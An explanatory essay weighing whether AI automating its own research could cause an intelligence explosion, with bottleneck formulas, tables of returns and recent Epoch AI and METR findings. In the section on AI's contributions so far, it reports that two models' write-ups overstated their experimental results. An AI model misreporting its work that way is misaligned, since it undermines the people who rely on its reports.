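Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that with powerful AI, biology could advance as far in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold acceleration is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for patients to respond to a treatment, now take up no more than a tenth of research time. Mukunda is sceptical of the forecast but notes that Amodei himself asked which other inputs would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. Amodei gave the example of particle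 physicists, who have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei and Mukunda agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much they slow progress. On Amodei's view, returns to intelligence can be very large and still have a limit.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He reasoned that if brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that he co-founded.

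Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's, so comparing people can't show what a very different mind could do. He adds that by Chollet's reasoning, one could look at the smartest chimpanzees, notice that they don't build rockets, and conclude that no human could walk on the Moon.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that at least one large gain in intelligence had enormous returns, but not that the next one will. Rockets took both human brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. People 10,000 years ago had brains much like ours and built no rockets, which supports Chollet's point about the environment, but no environment has enabled chimpanzees to build one.

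Yudkowsky thinks a machine might not need thousands of years to build its own knowledge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is strong evidence that one system can outdo a whole civilisation at some tasks. However, Go gives a program immediate and perfect feedback, and Mukunda also expects high returns on problems like this.

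Yudkowsky also contrasts ability with numbers, using a single chess game from 1999 in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people. They coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. One game is little evidence, but it fits the suspicion that many ordinary researchers can't replace an exceptional one.

Even Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in high returns, doesn't expect them to be proportional. He imagines running the brains of AI researchers a thousand times faster in a virtual world where they have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI research might then go 50 times faster rather than a thousand. By Amdahl's law, this would mean that about 2% of the work couldn't be sped up. He also guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor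 of five at most.

Yudkowsky largely accepts Chollet's observation that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, and would not expect a single unified AI to have the same problem. He offers little evidence for this explanation, which also doesn't account for the growing difficulty of discoveries.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, calculates how much research is possible when AI can do some of the tasks involved but not all. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity cannot exceed

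L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human research labour, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At σ = 0, the extra work doesn't help at all, just as extra wheels don't help a car that has no engine. The higher σ is, the more the extra work helps. For example, a very thorough analysis might partly compensate for having run few experiments.

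The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where research capacity is the harmonic mean of the work on all the tasks. To find it, one takes 1 divided by the amount of work on each task, averages the results, and divides 1 by that average. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks, so α = 0.9. With unlimited computing, the work on those tasks is infinite, and 1 divided by infinity is zero. All the human researchers can then concentrate on the other tenth of the tasks, so each of these gets ten times as much work as if they had spread themselves evenly, or 10L. The average over all tasks is

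0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/(10L) = 1/(100L)

and research capacity is therefore 100L, or 100 times what the humans could do alone. One factor of ten comes from moving the researchers to the remaining tasks, and the other from the unlimited work on the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere.

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as a baseline and considers values from 0 to 0.83. The table gives the maximum research capacity as a multiple of L.

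| σ | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | about 370 | about 130,000 |
| 0.83 | 59 | about 760,000 | about 580 billion |

The top row gives the same tenfold limit at 90% as Amdahl's law. The other rows give much higher limits, and across Tadepalli's range of σ the limit at 90% varies from 10 to about 760,000. The formula therefore shows that partial automation has a limit, but until someone measures σ more precisely, that limit could be low enough to matter very soon or too high to matter at all.

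Real computing is also limited. Let X be the work that AI can do, counted in human researchers. Capacity can't exceed L + X, the total supply of labour. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing for the equivalent of a million more, and σ is 0.5. The next table shows its research capacity with that much computing and with twice as much.

| Tasks automated | Capacity with X = 1 million | Capacity with X = 2 million | Gain |
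|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,920 | 9,960 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 505,000 | 671,000 | 33% |
| 100% | 1,000,100 | 2,000,100 | 100% |

At 90% automation, adding a second million AI researchers is nearly useless, because the 100 humans can't keep up with them. With full automation, the company never has to wait for humans, and doubling the computing doubles the research. Someone who watched the company at 90% might conclude that adding more AI had stopped helping, shortly before automating the last tasks made it help more than ever. In this case, a plateau in results wouldn't reliably predict even the next few years.

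Tadepalli warns that the model isn't suited to full automation, because it assumes some tasks always remain for humans. The model also leaves out the computing needed to run experiments, which might become the next bottleneck. If it did, the last row of the table would be too optimistic.

### When AI improves AI

If AI systems do the research that improves AI, higher ability could lead to faster gains in ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the rate at which intelligence grows as "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. Better AI researchers increase the effort applied, but the effort required also rises as the easiest ideas are used up, as in Thorstad's fish pond. Progress speeds up only if the effort applied grows faster than the effort required.

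Economists use r for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research it does each day. If r is above 1, the AI's daily research grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next doubling of efficiency, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the amount needed grows faster, and progress slows. In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

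Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used data on computer vision to estimate r. Tadepalli gives their central figure as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these figures would imply if the first doubling took 100 days and r never changed.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6,400 days, or about 17.5 years |
| 1.0 | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 63 days |
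| 3.6 | 14 days |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within about two and a half years, so the estimate can't hold indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency can double at most 30 times, a billionfold gain, and that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. An r that starts at 1.2 then drops to 1 after five doublings, and one that starts at 3.6 drops to 1 after about 22. After that, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

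*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a limit on efficiency gains and gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. But nobody has measured this limit. In a comment on the paper, one of the two researchers explains that they asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the answers. The researcher calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

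Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad doubts it could do so for long. He points out that even a slight fall in research productivity becomes a large one after many rounds of improvement. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The game ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because a linear rise in Elo corresponds to exponential growth in playing strength. His point about compounding doesn't depend on the scale of measurement in the same way, and anyone who assumes a limit on software already accepts much of it.

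Tadepalli's own contribution is to divide the return into two parts. Efficiency is how much work AI does on a task with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. Growth accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, humans still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

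To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do until then. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, comfortably above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

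At this rate, doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain acceleration. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Past trends are therefore consistent with either an acceleration or a slowdown once AI does most of the research.

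### What AI has added to AI research so far

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent better ways to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent training method in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, then asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent a technique that would bring a similar improvement. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

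The test compared the models with only one invention, a method that had worked well enough to publish. Many human projects produce nothing as good, so a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen far short. The result is therefore good evidence that the two models could not yet replace the best human inventors of training methods, but weak evidence that they were worse than an average researcher.

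AI can speed up research without inventing new methods, by writing code and running experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of AI research at Anthropic that METR published in November. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to the research, and observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

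The two findings are compatible. Under Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5, AI with enough computing power could double research capacity by taking over as little as 29% of the tasks. The remaining tasks could include all those that require an original idea.

Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully automating its own improvement, with no clear bottleneck. But a bottleneck that limits research to 100 times the human level would be very hard to notice when capacity has only doubled. METR's finding is therefore stronger evidence that returns are high now than that they will stay high.
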